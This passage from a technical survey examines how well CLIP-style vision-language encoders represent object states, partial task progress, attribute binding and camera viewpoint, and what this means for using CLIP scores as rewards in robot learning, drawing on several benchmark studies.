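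Reporting bias doesn't necessarily predict a plateau followed by a jump, either, because people may leave out the finished state too. A photograph of a kitchen with one drawer open may be captioned "kitchen". If "open drawer" appeared in 2% of captions of closed drawers and 4% of captions of open ones, the score would rise by only about 0.007 over the whole task, even at the optimum of CLIP's loss. Ordinary noise could hide a rise that small, and the curve would then show no clear jump, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues and Luu and colleagues describe for their drawer task.

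One result counts against the idea that captions ignore the middle of a task. *Look for the Change* (Souček, Alayrac and colleagues, 2022) used CLIP to find moments in long web videos of changes such as peeling an apple or melting butter. CLIP's best-matching frame was correct in 63% of cases for the action and 30% for the object's states, perhaps because captions often describe what someone is doing. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since an action that fills more of the video is easier to hit by chance. Recognising that someone is peeling an apple also doesn't show how much peel is left, which a reward needs to reflect.

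Kamath and colleagues also tested whether models perform poorly on concepts that captions rarely mention. They gave OpenCLIP models 200 images, each with one caption that placed the scene before an event and one that placed it after. Five models of increasing size scored between 52 and 59%, where guessing gives 50%. Across 32 combinations of model and training data, more computation did not improve performance. The link between rarity and poor performance is a correlation, and rare words may describe things that are hard to see. Kamath and colleagues changed the training data in only one experiment, which tested counting in LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy was 54.4% after further training on data rich in counts and 50.7% after further training on the same amount of ordinary data.

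### Objects and their states

*Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of object states in CLIP. It uses 25,735 frames from videos collected by Souček and colleagues, covering 44 kinds of object in 96 states. For each frame, CLIP ViT-L/14 had to choose among ten descriptions: the correct one (such as "whole apple"), descriptions of the same object in other states, and descriptions of unrelated objects.

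CLIP chose the right object in 92% of frames and the right state in 61%. With about two states per object, a model that recognised objects as well as CLIP and then guessed the state would score between 40 and 50% on state. This is a more suitable baseline than the 10% Newman and colleagues give for random guessing. CLIP's scores therefore carry some information about state, though much less than about the object.

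State accuracy fell to 41% when the alternatives included rewordings of the wrong state, such as "chocolate that is not melted" for a picture of melted chocolate. Part of this drop probably reflects errors in processing language rather than images. Kamath and colleagues found that OpenCLIP ignores the word "not", and a model that does so would read this wrong answer as a description of melted chocolate.

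Newman and colleagues repeated the test with other models on 1,736 frames whose labels people had checked:

| Model | State accuracy, ordinary alternatives | State accuracy, reworded alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 65.5% | 46.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 65.3% | 46.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G-14 | 71.0% | 49.4% |
| SigLIP | 79.1% | 57.2% |
| FLAVA | 61.4% | 62.0% |

Larger and newer encoders did better. The newest CLIP-style encoder in the table is SigLIP, from 2023, so the results don't cover SigLIP 2 or MetaCLIP 2.

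Cropping each picture to the object barely changed CLIP's result (64.2% instead of 65.5%), so small objects and busy backgrounds don't explain these errors. Object size and background may still matter in robot tasks, where a peg can be 7 pixels wide.

Newman and colleagues included only irreversible changes, such as slicing and melting. They deliberately left out reversible ones, such as opening and closing a door, so their test doesn't cover drawers. They also didn't test whether CLIP places a half-sliced apple between a whole one and a sliced one.

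Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two large image collections for pairs of images that CLIP confuses. The CLIP vectors in each pair had a cosine above 0.95, but the vectors from DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, had a cosine below 0.6. The visible differences within these pairs fell into nine types, including "state and condition". They then tested CLIP-style models on 15 pairs for each type, counting a pair as correct only if the model matched both images with their descriptions.

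On state and condition, OpenAI's ViT-L-14 got 3 of the 15 pairs right. SigLIP got 8, and the best model, DFN ViT-H-14, got 11. MetaCLIP's ViT-L-14, which is the same size as OpenAI's, got 10. Tong and colleagues list state and condition as one of only two types that improved with larger models and more data. But the comparison is biased against OpenAI's model because they found the original pairs by looking for that model's mistakes. With 15 pairs, each pair changes a model's score by almost 7 percentage points.

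Work from 2025 suggests that larger models that answer questions about images have similar trouble, though it does not measure CLIP scores. *STATUS Bench* reports that models that did well on one of its three object-state tasks often failed another on the same pair of images. *VisualTrans* lists recognizing intermediate states among its main difficulties.

### Frames from the middle of a change

Two studies of cooking videos include objects partway through a change. In *Learning Object State Changes in Videos*, Xue, Ashutosh and Grauman (2023) had people mark when an object was in its initial state, changing, or in its end state in 5,424 clips. For a chicken, they used CLIP to compare every frame with "whole chicken", "shredding chicken" and "shredded chicken".

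CLIP's F1 score, which penalizes both missed frames and false alarms, was 26.9% for familiar combinations of object and action, compared with 46.4% for a video model that Xue and colleagues trained. These figures are averages over the three stages, so they don't show whether the middle stage was the hardest.

CLIP did better when it had to find only the best frame for each stage. It was right 47.5% of the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for a frame picked at random. VideoCLIP, which was trained on video, was only slightly better on this measure (48.3%) but clearly better across all frames (F1 of 36.6%). CLIP's highest scores were therefore more reliable than its scores for the rest of the video, but a dense reward depends on both.

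*SPOC* (Mandikal, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP can distinguish finished from unfinished regions of the same object, such as a half-chopped avocado. The researchers used CLIP to compare each region with two descriptions, such as "whole avocado" and "chopped avocado pieces", and annotators marked which regions were finished. The average overlap with the annotators' regions was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.27 for random labels. On videos from head-mounted cameras, CLIP did only slightly better than random labels, at 0.20 against 0.18.

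Half-changed objects were harder even for the model that Mandikal and colleagues trained for this task. Its overlap was 0.50 on all frames but 0.33 on frames from the middle of a change, partly because an earlier step sometimes outlined the whole object as one region, which made it impossible to label the two parts separately.

### Which object has which property

A goal sentence often names objects that are in view from the start, so the CLIP score can track progress only if it depends on how those objects relate. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether models can distinguish between captions that contain the same words. For one image of a crouched cat and an open door, the wrong caption swapped the two adjectives.

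CLIP chose correctly in 62% of such cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a weak result, since someone who had never seen the picture could reject "the open cat". For spatial relations, such as which of two things is behind the other, CLIP chose correctly 56% of the time.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that training does little to make a model learn such structure. When they shuffled the words in captions or rearranged pieces of the images, most models still matched images with captions nearly as well. Kamath and colleagues similarly argue that training with the contrastive loss need not teach a model rare details, even when captions mention them.

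### Camera view and incidental change

Of these analyses, only the one by Zhou and colleagues uses robot scenes. They rendered five Meta-World tasks (pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, pushing an object and opening a window) from three viewpoints. They then plotted CLIP's image vectors with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. The images grouped by viewpoint instead of by task.

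This is less surprising than it sounds, because all five tasks have the same robot arm and similar surroundings. Two pictures from one camera therefore share most of their content. A t-SNE map, which shows which vectors are neighbours, can also hide smaller differences that are enough to separate the tasks.

Clustering by viewpoint becomes a problem for the reward if the sentence vector responds to it. Let $\Delta\mathbf{x}$ be the change in the image vector between two frames and $\mathbf{l}$ the sentence vector, with all vectors scaled to length 1 before taking the difference. The score changes by

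$$
\Delta\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{l} = \lVert\Delta\mathbf{x}\rVert\cos\theta
$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the sentence. Suppose that opening a drawer moves the image vector by 0.05, with a cosine of 0.4 to the sentence. The score rises by 0.02. If a shift of the camera moves the vector by 0.30 in a direction that has almost nothing to do with the sentence, with a cosine of −0.1, the score falls by 0.03. A large irrelevant change can outweigh a small relevant one even when the sentence points mostly in the right direction.

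Zhou and colleagues tested this by switching cameras at random every five steps along an expert trajectory. The raw CLIP reward swung sharply with the switches. This directly demonstrates a spurious fluctuation, though few robots change cameras so abruptly. The result is most relevant to cameras on a wrist or a moving robot. Changes in viewpoint can't explain Wang and colleagues' noisy curves if their camera stayed still.

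Zhou and colleagues compared images from the same five tasks with all five instructions and found weak matching, which fits this account. If camera and background determine most of the image vector, each instruction gets similar scores with images from all the tasks. After they retrained the encoder to separate scene from viewpoint, every image scored highest with its own instruction. Images of the pushing task still scored low with all five instructions, which they attribute to the task's nearly empty table. The retraining also included a loss that pulled scene vectors towards their instructions, so the improvement isn't independent evidence that viewpoint caused the mismatch.

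### Missing information or the wrong direction

A CLIP score may be poor because the image vector doesn't record the object's state, or because it records the state in a direction that the sentence vector isn't aligned with. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict one property from fixed vectors, help distinguish these causes. If a probe succeeds where the CLIP score fails, the image vector does contain the information.

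*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports such a case, using computer-generated pictures of two coloured shapes. CLIP chose correctly between captions such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" 58% of the time on test images. A linear probe on the same image vectors correctly identified the colour of a given shape in 96% of test cases, including combinations of colour and shape absent from its training data.

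With eight colours, random guessing would give about 12%. As a stricter control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to record only which colours and shapes were present, without linking each colour to its shape, and a probe on those image vectors still reached 66%. The evidence for linked information is therefore the gap between 66% and 96%.

They then corrected the sentence vectors instead of the image vectors, applying one learned matrix to every sentence while both encoders stayed fixed. This raised the rate of choosing the correct caption from 58% to 95%. Kang and colleagues proved that one shared space can't represent every combination of objects and attributes, but good results are evidently still possible in simple scenes. On the photographs that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had used to test attributes, a matrix trained on COCO captions raised accuracy less, from 63% to 69%.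 The probe's accuracy also fell to about 60% in pictures with many objects.

This complicates Newman and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's encoders fail to represent object states distinctly. Their evidence is the low score against sentences, plus t-SNE maps in which sentences group by object and pictures of raw and cooked bacon don't separate clearly. Koishigarina and colleagues' image vectors also scored poorly against sentences, but a probe could still extract the information from them. Newman and colleagues did not train a probe for states, so their results don't show whether the image vectors lack state information or whether comparing them with sentences fails to detect it.

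A high similarity between two images doesn't settle the matter either. If two image vectors have a cosine of $c$, their scores with any one sentence can differ by as much as

$$
\lVert \mathbf{x}_1 - \mathbf{x}_2 \rVert = \sqrt{2(1-c)}
$$

For the pairs that Tong and colleagues call "CLIP-blind", with a cosine of 0.95, the two images' scores against the same sentence can differ by at most 0.32. Two robot frames with a cosine of 0.999 could still differ by up to 0.045, about as much as the score rises over a whole task in the invented drawer example. To reach these limits, the sentence's vector would have to point exactly along the difference between the two image vectors. But the limits show that nearly identical image vectors can still give a usable reward.

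The closest comparison for progress through a task again comes from Mandikal and colleagues, who tested LIV on their cooking videos. They used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently the distance to the goal shrank over time, where −1 means that each frame was closer to the goal than all earlier frames. LIV scored −0.47 when the goal was the last frame, but −0.03, almost no relation to time, when the goal was a sentence. The score of −0.47 is respectable, because even progress calculated from the annotators' own markings reached only −0.67.

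The image vectors therefore changed in an orderly way that the sentence did not capture. Some of that order may be unrelated to the food, since frames near the end of a video also share camera position and lighting. LIV also had further training on kitchen videos, so plain CLIP's vectors may be less orderly.

The *VITA* comparison on toy-kitchen videos comes closer to a probe of plain CLIP. A network trained on CLIP's fixed vectors, one frame at a time, tracked the order of the frames better than the CLIP score did, so the vectors held more information about progress than their similarity to the sentence reflected. The remaining information may be missing from the vectors, or this network may not have learned to extract it.
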